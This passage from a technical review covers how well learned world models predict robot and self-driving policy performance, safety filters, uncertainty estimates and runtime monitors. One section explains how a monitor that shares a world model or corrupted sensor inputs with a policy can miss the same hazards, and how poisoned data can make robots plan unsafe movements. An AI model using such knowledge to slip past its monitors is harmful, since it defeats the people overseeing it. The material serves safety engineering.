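Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real attempts, and the world model predicts 95%, 90% and 85%. The correlation between predicted and real success rates is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the predicted failure rates (5%, 10% and 15%) are a quarter of the real ones (20%, 40% and 60%). A team using these predictions would pick the right policy but expect it to fail once in twenty attempts instead of once in five.

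If the model instead predicted 90% for the best policy and 95% for the second best, the correlation would fall to 0.5. The MMRV would rise to 0.133, because two of the three policies would be ranked in the wrong order and their actual performance differs by 20 points.

Yu and colleagues therefore want tests of policy evaluation to cover both the ranking and the predicted values. In *Beckmann World Models* (2026), for example, two world models scored seven policies for the simulated PushT task. The two models' scores correlated about equally well with the simulator's, but one model's scores were off by 0.010 on average and the other's by 0.020.

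### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

Google DeepMind's test covered ordinary scenes, altered scenes and dangerous ones. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it takes the current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses as input. From these, it generates the views of all four robot cameras together as tiles of one picture.

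The study tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics vision-language-action model on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in Spanish. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Including the tests on altered scenes described below, the study required more than 1,600 real trials.

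*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026), an analysis of what such comparisons guarantee, lists a correlation of 0.88 and an MMRV of 0.03 for the ordinary scenes. With only eight policies, the usual 95% interval for this correlation is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.98. The simulator predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, the opposite of the apple mistake. Faults in the generated video may be one reason. In one rollout, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

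Choromanski and colleagues created the altered scenes by using an image editor to change the overhead view of an ordinary scene and a second version of Veo to generate the other three views to match. They then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran five of the policies in both the generated and the real versions.

| Change to the scene | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
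| Coloured cloth as background | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Small unfamiliar soft toy on the table | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Large unfamiliar soft toy on the table | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The predictions were worst when the robot had to handle something new. All five policies did badly there, which left little difference between them to predict. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.56 could also easily be chance.

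For the strongest policy, the simulator also ranked the changes by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. It correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The videos also showed a reason unfamiliar objects were difficult. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy moved toward a banana, which it knew from training.

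### Other comparisons with real robots

*WorldGym* (2025) shows how the direction of the error can depend on the policy. The paper's first version compared a world model's predictions with exact success rates from LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks described earlier. It tested OpenVLA, a policy whose attempts had supplied part of the world model's training data. The predictions were too low on all four groups of tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of attempts, while the world model predicted 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%.

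The researchers then added random noise to the policy's movements, which was not in the world model's training data. With a little noise, the policy's real success rate fell to 9%, but the model predicted 50%. With the most noise, the policy never succeeded, but the model predicted 12%. The model still ranked the noisy versions correctly.

Part of the underestimate may come from the judge model, GPT-4o. It recognised 95% of the successes in LIBERO videos but only 81% in videos of a real robot, though it rarely labelled a failure as a success. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), *WorldGym*'s released code gives the judge only three frames of each 40-frame rollout, so the judge can miss a brief collision.

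A later version of *WorldGym* compared three policies on 17 tasks, with ten real trials of each combination. The correlation across all 51 combinations was 0.78. This is lower than the figures from other studies, but those compare averages over many trials and tasks, and averaging removes much of the noise.

*DreamDojo* (2026) tested successive training checkpoints of one policy on one task, packing fruit into a bag with an AgiBot robot. Each of the 20 scenes had a real episode of about 80 seconds and a generated one from the same first frame, and people scored both by the number of fruits packed. The correlation between real and generated scores was 0.995, and the MMRV was 0.003. Checkpoints from early and late in training can differ widely in skill, which makes them easier to rank than finished policies. The DreamDojo model often predicted higher success than the robot achieved, which the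 paper attributes to the model's trouble generating subtle failures. In *WorldOracle*, the same model did poorly at predicting the outcomes of individual attempts over two minutes. Errors in single cases can cancel out in a ranking, as with judge models.

*RoboWorld* has the strongest ranking result from 2026, because it combines closed-loop rollouts with eight generalist policies and a public record of real trials. That record is RoboArena, a leaderboard for which several laboratories compare policies in pairs on the same type of robot arm. *RoboWorld* started from images of those trials, let each policy act inside the world model, and had GPT-4o score the videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, close to the 0.976 that would result if only two neighbouring policies swapped places. Repeating the leaderboard's trials in the world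 model took 100 H100 GPU-hours for all eight policies. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which appears to describe the same study, reports 4,188 rollouts.

The correlation depends on the scoring, and Viola lists four versions. With *RoboWorld*'s own score and Gemini as the judge, it was 0.944. When the judges gave a plain success or failure instead, it was 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini. An engineer estimating failures would need the plain success rate.

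Two further tests found similar agreement. Runway, a company that makes video generators, had people rate 1,450 generated rollouts of eight RoboArena policies and reports a correlation of 0.95. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. However, the world model in this second test replayed the actions each policy had chosen in the real session, so this kind of test can check a world model but cannot predict a policy's performance before the policy has run.

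How closely a world model's predictions match real results can depend on what information it was trained with. *Physical Canvas* (2026) ran the same three policies in two versions of its world model, one trained with the physical state of the scene and one without. The average correlation with real success was 0.89 with this information and 0.60 without it.

### What a high correlation guarantees

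A few very bad policies are enough to produce a high correlation, even if the world model ranks the good ones wrongly. Suppose four of eight policies succeed in 5%, 5%, 10% and 10% of attempts and the other four in 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A world model predicts the first four rates exactly but reverses the order of the other four. The correlation is still 0.90, but a team relying on the model would choose the 60% policy over the 90% one. The MMRV is 0.125, which does indicate a problem.

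Viola calculates the largest loss possible for a given correlation or MMRV, where the loss is the best available policy's real success rate minus the chosen policy's. For Veo's ordinary scenes, the correlation of 0.88 alone allows a loss of up to 70 percentage points. The MMRV of 0.03 limits the loss to 24 points, or 12 if one policy clearly comes first in the simulator. Even a correlation of 0.995, which *SimFoundry* (2026) reports for five policies on one task in a physics simulation, allows a loss of 14 points. These are worst cases across all conceivable simulators. Viola shows that losses are far below these limits when a simulator's errors are purely random, but in one published comparison, the actual loss of about 4 points equaled the maximum that the MMRV allowed.

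The guarantees also cover only the policies and tasks in the comparison. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. This risk is most obvious for policies trained inside the same world model. By Viola's calculation, extending a five-point guarantee to new tasks requires at least 120 randomly chosen tasks, even if the simulator makes no mistakes on them. The robot studies with full results had at most 17 tasks.

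A safer use of these rankings is to shortlist policies and then test the shortlist on the robot. Viola estimates that, if the published success rates were exact, this would save between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of eight published comparisons and none in the eighth.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to look for dangerous behaviour in scenes that would be risky to set up for real. A language model helped build the scenes, each with an image and a request. It kept a scene only if it contained a hazard, judging the danger required both the image and the request, and the request left a choice open, such as which of two bottles to pick up or where to hold a knife. They excluded requests whose wording alone shows they are dangerous, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a filter can reject those without a simulation.

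In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. It shut the lid without first moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, ran the policy on the real robot, and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

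After that confirmation, the finding no longer depends on the quality of the simulator. The policy sometimes reaches for a block without avoiding a hand, and engineers can add training data or a safety limit before anyone gets hurt.

The search picks scenes because they are dangerous, so if the robot touches the hand in half of them, that is weak evidence of how often it would do so during a normal week in a kitchen. To estimate that frequency, engineers would have to draw scenes at random from the places where the robot will work. Hazards may also remain after the search stops finding new ones, since it covers only scenes that a person or a language model proposed.

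A simulator that wrongly shows a safe outcome does more damage than one that raises a false alarm. The hardware test exposes false alarms, but nobody rebuilds a scene in which the simulated robot behaved well. Suppose a policy would touch the hand in 50 of 1,000 scenes. The simulator shows contact in 30 of those and in 10 harmless ones. The team rebuilds all 40 and confirms contact in 30, so the simulator looks reliable, but it missed 20 dangerous scenes among the 960 that passed.

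To find such misses, the team has to rebuild some of the scenes that looked safe, with a dummy hand. This takes many trials, because a random 100 of the 960 would contain only about two dangerous scenes on average, with an 11% chance of containing none. The team can also replay recorded failures in the world model and count how many it reproduces. I expect the misses to be worst for accidents involving people, because robot recordings rarely show any. Google also filtered unsafe content out of Veo's pretraining videos, which may have removed some footage of accidents.

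### Clean trials and rare failures

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 20 clean trials it is 14%, and after 300 it is 1%. So 300 clean trials support the statement "below 1%" and nothing stronger. At just under 1%, a robot that makes 500 attempts a day could still fail almost five times a day. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%.

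Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes 30,000 trials without a failure. At eight seconds each, that is 67 hours of movement, not counting the time to reset the scene, and all of the trials have to be repeated if the policy changes.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the robot's later work. If a team runs ten trials from each of 30 starting scenes and the scene alone determines the outcome, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%.

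A world model can easily supply 300,000 trials without a failure, which would put the bound on the failure rate inside the model at 0.001%. If the model shows a failure in only a share $q$ of the cases where the real robot would fail, the bound on the real rate after $n$ such trials is roughly $3/(nq)$. Estimating $q$ requires real failures. Reproducing all of 20 recorded failures supports a $q$ above 86%, but only for failures like those 20. For a kind of accident that the model never shows, $q$ is zero, and simulated trials can't bound the real rate however many are run.

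### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

When failures are common enough to count, a few real trials can correct a simulator's average. The method is prediction-powered inference, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. The team runs a policy in many simulated settings and repeats $n$ settings on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

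$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the real outcome in a paired setting, $f_i$ the simulated outcome in the same setting, and the $f_j$ are the outcomes of $N$ further simulated trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in the simulator and 30 times on the robot, and every trial that succeeds on the robot also succeeds in the simulator. The correction is (30 − 44)/50, or −28 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 62%.

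The simulated trials improve precision only modestly because the correction is still based on 50 trials. The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. Adding the 1,000 simulated trials lowers the standard error to 6.4 points, about the same reduction as eight more real trials would give.

Consistent errors are easier to correct than erratic ones. In this example, the simulator was wrong in 14 paired trials, each time predicting success when the robot failed. If seven of those errors had instead been predictions of failure when the robot succeeded, the simulator's average would have been right, but the correction would have varied more than the real outcomes, so the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

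Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator, rather than a world model, and a real Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy food. They measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 points. Achieving the same interval with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the simulations saved over 20%. In a third comparison, the correlation was about zero and the simulations brought no benefit.

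The confidence interval stays valid no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the real trials are a random sample of the settings that matter. But it applies only to one policy in one range of settings. If either changes, the old correction can make the estimate worse.

In *WorldGym*, a correction based on one policy can be badly wrong for another. The world model's prediction for the original OpenVLA policy was on average 24 points too low over the four groups of tasks. Adding those 24 points to the 50% predicted for the slightly noisy version would give 74%, but the real figure was 9%. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for validating again after a policy update, even if the simulator stays the same. The same applies when the robot moves to a kitchen with different objects or lighting.

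The method also can't rule out rare failures from a small number of paired trials. If neither the robot nor the simulator has an accident in 60 paired trials, the correction is zero, but the real accident rate could still be as high as 5%.

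## Safety limits, uncertainty estimates and runtime monitors

Tests before deployment can easily miss an accident that happens once in a few thousand attempts, so engineers also want protection while the robot is working. A runtime monitor checks the robot's predicted or observed behaviour and can stop the robot or change its action. A world model can help by predicting a collision before the robot causes one. But somebody first has to define what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable.

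### Three ways to limit harm

The safety cost in the definition of a world model counts harm separately from reward, for example as 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Engineers could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the task reward, but then a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a simulated arm to lift a block from between two others and penalized it for toppling them. The arm still toppled at least one in 18 of 50 runs.

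A safety cost that is separate from the reward needs its own limit, and the same robot can meet one kind of limit and fail another. Suppose a robot's true collision rate is 2 runs in every 100, with one collision in each of those 2 runs.

| Kind of limit | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget | At most 0.02 collisions per run on average | Met |
| Chance limit | A collision in at most 1% of runs | Broken |
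| Hard rule | No collisions at all | Broken |

If both collisions happened in the same run, the robot would hit the same person twice but would also meet the chance limit, because only 1% of runs would contain a collision.

None of these limits covers a harm that nobody specified. If a limit applies only to collisions, a robot can spill bleach without violating it. *AnySafe* (2025) makes it easier to specify more harms later by letting a user show the robot's safety software an image of a situation to avoid. The software then treats similar situations as failures without new training, but the user still has to think of the harm.

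### Planning under a cost budget

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) sets a budget for average cost. It extends a Dreamer world model to predict costs as well as rewards. At every step, the planner uses this model to predict the reward and cost of many action sequences. If enough sequences stay within the budget, the planner keeps the ones with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences around these, repeats the process several times, and carries out only the first action before planning again.

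A plan covers only a short stretch of time, so the planner scales its predicted cost $C_H$ over $H$ steps up to a whole episode of $L$ steps:

$$\hat C = \frac{C_H}{H}\, L$$

Suppose a plan covers 15 steps of a 1,000-step episode and the budget is 25 collisions per episode. Scaled to the full episode, one predicted collision counts as about 67, so the planner rejects the plan whenever it has enough alternatives, even though the budget allows some collisions. An average budget can therefore be very strict about collisions that the world model predicts, but it does nothing about those the model misses.

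A variant of SafeDreamer corrects for some of these misses. It ranks the plans within the budget by predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ according to the costs of actual episodes. If the world model underestimates collisions, the actual collisions raise $\lambda$ and the planner becomes more careful. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. However, the agent learned by trial and error in the simulator, and a physical robot learning this way would have real collisions.

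### Blocking actions before it is too late

A planner has to balance safety against the task, whereas a safety filter, such as the one in the wax experiment, leaves the task to another policy or a human operator. It is hard to know when the filter should step in, because failure can become unavoidable well before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, if a robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards, the sweets may spill whatever it does next.

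Nakamura and colleagues look for these doomed states with reachability analysis, a method from control theory, which they apply to the internal states of a world model. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each internal state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure has happened. The safety value of a state is then

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot always takes the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. A negative $V$ therefore means that the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing.

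Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces both an estimate of $V$ and a safety policy that takes the safest action. When the robot is running, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value of that result is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

In one recording of the block task, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, and the blocks had fallen over by step 28. The filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 out of 50, and the arm finished the task in the other 40. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit. With a 10% limit, the arm toppled a block in 28% of runs. This fell to 22% with a 5% limit, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

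On a real arm, a policy that had learned to lift a bag of Skittles by the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags, though with one kind it intervened before the spill. The world model had trained on 1,300 recordings with Skittles, including 150 demonstrations in which they spilled, and had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

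### Randomness and ignorance

A filter could be more careful with the M&M's if it had an estimate of how unreliable the predictions were. A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. For example, a pushed box may sometimes slide and sometimes tip, and more data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as when the model has none on boxes of this kind, and collecting more would reduce it.

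Researchers often estimate ignorance by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. If $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is, the disagreement among $K$ networks is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

For example, two networks might estimate the probability that a box will tip. If both give 50%, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, so all of the uncertainty counts as randomness. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but neither prediction is uncertain on its own, so all of the uncertainty counts as ignorance.

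In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add this measure to the safety filter. Their filter treats a prediction with too much disagreement as a failure, so the safety policy also learns to avoid situations poorly covered by the world model's training data. They tested it on a simulated arm pulling the middle block out of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the new one. The share of runs left unfinished rose from 1% to 8%. A version that also counted randomness as danger reduced failures slightly more, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

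### What calibration guarantees

The filter needs a calibrated threshold for how much disagreement is too much. In general, an estimate is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that events predicted at 20% happen in about 20% of cases. Seo and colleagues use conformal calibration. They measure the disagreement on recordings that the networks have not trained on, and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of similar recordings would exceed it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the filter catches, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

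When examples of dangerous actions exist, engineers can calibrate a safety filter on them directly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a classifier to give dangerous actions high scores, and the filter accepts every action that scores below a threshold. They collected 598 hazardous actions and wanted the filter to accept at most 2% of new ones. The threshold is the 11th-lowest score among the 598, because 2% of 599 (one more than the number collected) rounds down to 11.

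The guarantee assumes that new hazards come from the same source as the recorded ones, which in this study came from random movements. A planner proposes different actions, so the resulting hazards may go undetected more often. Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Confident and wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions kept agreeing, and the measured uncertainty stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

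Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in Dreamer-type world models on four simulated tasks. They started rollouts from unfamiliar situations and had the model predict 50 steps ahead. The disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The rollouts seem to drift towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree even though the real robot would be in a different situation. The world models also overestimated the reward. Anyone who uses disagreement to decide how far ahead to trust such a model would therefore trust it more as its predictions got worse.

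Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tried three warning signs that need no extra training:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and back
- how much the prediction shifts between the last noise-removal steps
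- how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise

On about 9,000 new clips, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with prediction error, after adjusting for how much was moving in the scene. Errors were concentrated where training data were scarce.

These findings are compatible with those of Berger and colleagues, who followed individual rollouts over time. Hansen and Wang compared short clips across many tasks, and some tasks are harder to predict than others, which alone would produce a correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.8, some clips can have a low warning sign and a large error, and a monitor would miss them. Predictions from different noise can also differ because the outcome is random, so their disagreement can reflect that randomness as well as gaps in what the model has learned.

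*MEND* (2026) tries to repair bad predictions by looking for the parts of a predicted scene that seem wrong and moving them towards states that are valid under the model. I doubt this would catch the false apple lift, since an apple in a closed gripper is a valid state.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

A monitor can check a world model's predictions against later measurements instead of relying on the model's own confidence. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had a 600-gram quadcopter fly around the corners of a square while a world model predicted its position, speed and rotation 16 steps ahead. When they hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, the average difference between predicted and measured values rose to a clear peak, then fell once the quadcopter had regained its balance.

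Another of their experiments shows why an alarm threshold is hard to choose. After a simulated arm had picked up a ball and was holding it, the researchers made its elbow joint turn three times as far as normal for the same command. The prediction error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 while the undamaged arm was picking up the ball, so a fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would have raised a false alarm during normal work. Domberg and Schildbach suggest watching individual measurements, such as the elbow's speed, instead of the average. They also stress that prediction error does not directly measure danger.

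Cao and Bansal use the error to adjust a safety filter instead of triggering an alarm. After each step, they compare the predicted internal state with the one inferred from the new camera image. The filter then assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by up to a radius $q$, and uses the worst safety value within that distance:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\|\,\le\, q} V(z)$$

The radius grows after unexpectedly large errors and shrinks while the predictions are good. In the car example, the error jumped as soon as the car reached the slippery patch, and the filter steered it away in time.

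They also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, the new filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any other. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter of Seo and colleagues, which relies on disagreement between networks, also prevented many failures, so such disagreement does detect some unfamiliar dangers.

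### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm helps only if the robot can still reach a safe state. In the block example, an alarm at step 20 would come six steps after the last chance to save the blocks, but eight steps before they had fallen, so it would count as a success in a study that counts detected failures. A more useful measure is how many alarms come early enough for a specified response to work.

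Checking predictions against outcomes costs time. Domberg and Schildbach's error is complete only after all 16 predicted steps have passed. At 15 steps per second, which is a typical rate for a robot arm, this takes about 1.07 seconds. For a speed $v$, a delay $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 53 centimetres before the alarm and another 6 centimetres while stopping. Comparing only one step ahead, as Cao and Bansal do, shortens the delay, but the monitor can still detect a problem only after it occurs. Domberg and Schildbach did not test an emergency stop.

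Stopping can also be dangerous: a quadcopter that switches off its motors falls, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a hotplate lets the pan overheat. Mootz and colleagues therefore define safety in terms of a specific backup response. A state is recoverable if starting the backup there avoids every failure and ends somewhere safe. The filter accepts an action only if it predicts that the next state will be recoverable, and otherwise starts the backup. If the robot begins in a recoverable state and the backup works as assumed, the robot can reach a failure only if the filter wrongly accepts an action.

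### Shared mistakes and deliberate interference

A monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose a policy and its monitor each overlook an obstacle in 10% of scenes. Both will miss it in 1% of scenes if their mistakes are independent, but in up to 10% if the mistakes come from the same world model.

Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block. The block appears in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. One filter used the planner's internal state, while another had a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger. Both filters roughly met the 2% limit across all hazards, most of which involved walls.

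| | Planner's internal state | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions that the filter refused | 30% | 16% |
| Reachable goals that the ball reached | 39% | 72% |

The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter that used the planner's internal state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The planner's encoder had discarded the information about the block, so no classifier built on top of it could have distinguished the scenes. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

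Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped much less, with 11.6% of the block hazards still getting through. These results come from one maze and one world model. A separate encoder also can't help with anything the camera doesn't record.

People can also cause such mistakes on purpose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which corrupted training data or sensor inputs lead robots and vehicles to misjudge a scene or plan unsafe movements. Most of the attacks on camera-based perception it lists were tested on existing datasets or in simulators, so it is unclear how often they would work on a robot in use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang and colleagues) describes similar risks for world models and notes that components that share data and representations can fail together. A monitor that gets the same corrupted images as the policy may therefore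 fail to raise an alarm. An independent sensor, such as a contact switch, would be harder to mislead at the same time.

### Proving safety relative to a world model

The evidence for filters and alarms comes from experiments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes aiming for proofs instead. Its framework has a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that world model. A proof can cover every situation the world model describes, which no number of trials can do.

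The main objection is that errors in the model carry over to the proof. If a world model shows a robot's arm passing harmlessly through a person's hand, someone could correctly prove that the robot never hurts the hand. Small errors can also add up. If a proof limits the chance of an accident to 0.1% over 60 steps, but the model's predictions are off by up to 0.001 in total variation at each step, the real chance could be almost 6%, by the error bound from the section on theory.

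A proof can allow for this by requiring a safety margin. Mootz and colleagues describe earlier results showing that a filter on a world model's internal state keeps the real system safe if its margin covers the model's prediction error and the information lost by the encoder. But calculating these margins requires knowing the true state of the world, and a robot normally has only recordings.

For world models learned from camera images, the guarantees so far are much weaker than the proposal aims for. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter, because the world model, the failure classifier and the safety value could all be wrong. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds their filter's radius, but not on how often accidents happen. With the settings from their tomato experiment, there is at least a 75% chance that the error stays within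 the radius on at least 38% of the steps in a 100-step run.

The guarantee in the maze study is closer to what an engineer needs, since it limits the chance of accepting a hazardous action to 2%. But the limit applies to each hazardous action separately. If a planner proposes ten in one run, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 20%, even if they resemble the recorded hazards.

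## Records of deployed systems and what regulators ask for

A system in daily use meets conditions that researchers did not cover in their proofs and laboratory tests, so its accidents can reveal errors that the tests missed. But an accident reveals an error in a world model only if someone can work out that the model contributed to it.

### Where world models are in use

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities and tests its driving software in simulation. In February, Waymo (2026) announced that its new Waymo World Model generates the environments for these simulations. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from ordinary video, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images.

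Engineers can control a simulated drive by entering driving inputs, by rearranging the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model can also convert a dashcam video into the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

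The model is action-conditioned because it accepts driving inputs. The public evidence doesn't show whether it is also physically grounded, because Waymo published example videos but no comparison with real drives. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the announcement contains no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo may have compared the model with real drives internally. Such comparisons would be hardest for the rarest scenes, such as a car meeting an elephant, because hardly any real recordings of them exist.

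Waymo also uses the model for "what if" questions, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the recording doesn't show. If the model has learned that other drivers usually brake, it will tend to show this driver braking, and going first will look safe.

Other developers have described similar uses. In 2025, comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, reported training a driving policy inside a learned world model and running it in a real driver-assistance system under human supervision. Wayve and Tesla have presented learned simulators that generate camera views for testing their driving software. The robot maker 1X has described a world model that predicts how well different policies for its home robot will perform. These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe methods rather than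 months of ordinary use.

### What crash records show

In February 2026, Waymo said its cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles. In 2025, its safety researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million of these miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimated human crash rates for the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The comparison is more reliable for serious crashes because human drivers often don't report minor ones. It provides little evidence about deaths, because about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, and at that rate even 200 million miles would include only two or three deaths.

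This record is good evidence about Waymo's service as a whole but provides no evidence about the Waymo World Model. Genie 3 came out in August 2025, seven months after the last of the 56.7 million miles. The later total includes some newer driving, but Waymo's announcement doesn't identify any software changes made because of tests in the world model.

Even with that information, the model's effect would be hard to isolate, because the crash rate also depends on the sensors, the choice of cities and weather, the driving rules built into the software, and the remote staff who help cars that get stuck. A company could separate the effects by running two versions of its software on similar routes, one developed with the world model and one without. Suppose the version without it has one injury crash per million miles and the other has 20% fewer. Each version would need to drive about 350 million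 miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Robots are even harder to assess this way. Workplace accident records count injuries but usually not the hours robots worked, so they don't give an injury rate. A low count could mean that the robots are safe or that few are in use.

### Tracing an accident to a prediction

Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist who rolls out from behind a parked van. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) divides systems that use a world model into six stages, from collecting observations to updating the model. An error can start in any of them, and the crash could look the same in each case. The cameras may have missed the cyclist, or the internal state may no longer have included the cyclist behind the van. The world model may have predicted that the cyclist would wait. The planner may have given too little weight to avoiding a collision, or the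 brakes may have responded late.

To tell these causes apart, investigators need a log of the sensor data, the actions the planner considered, the model's prediction for each, the action the car took and what happened next. They can then rerun the planner with the cyclist's real movement in place of the predicted one. If the planner brakes in time, the wrong prediction contributed to the crash, but if it still drives on, correcting the prediction would not have been enough.

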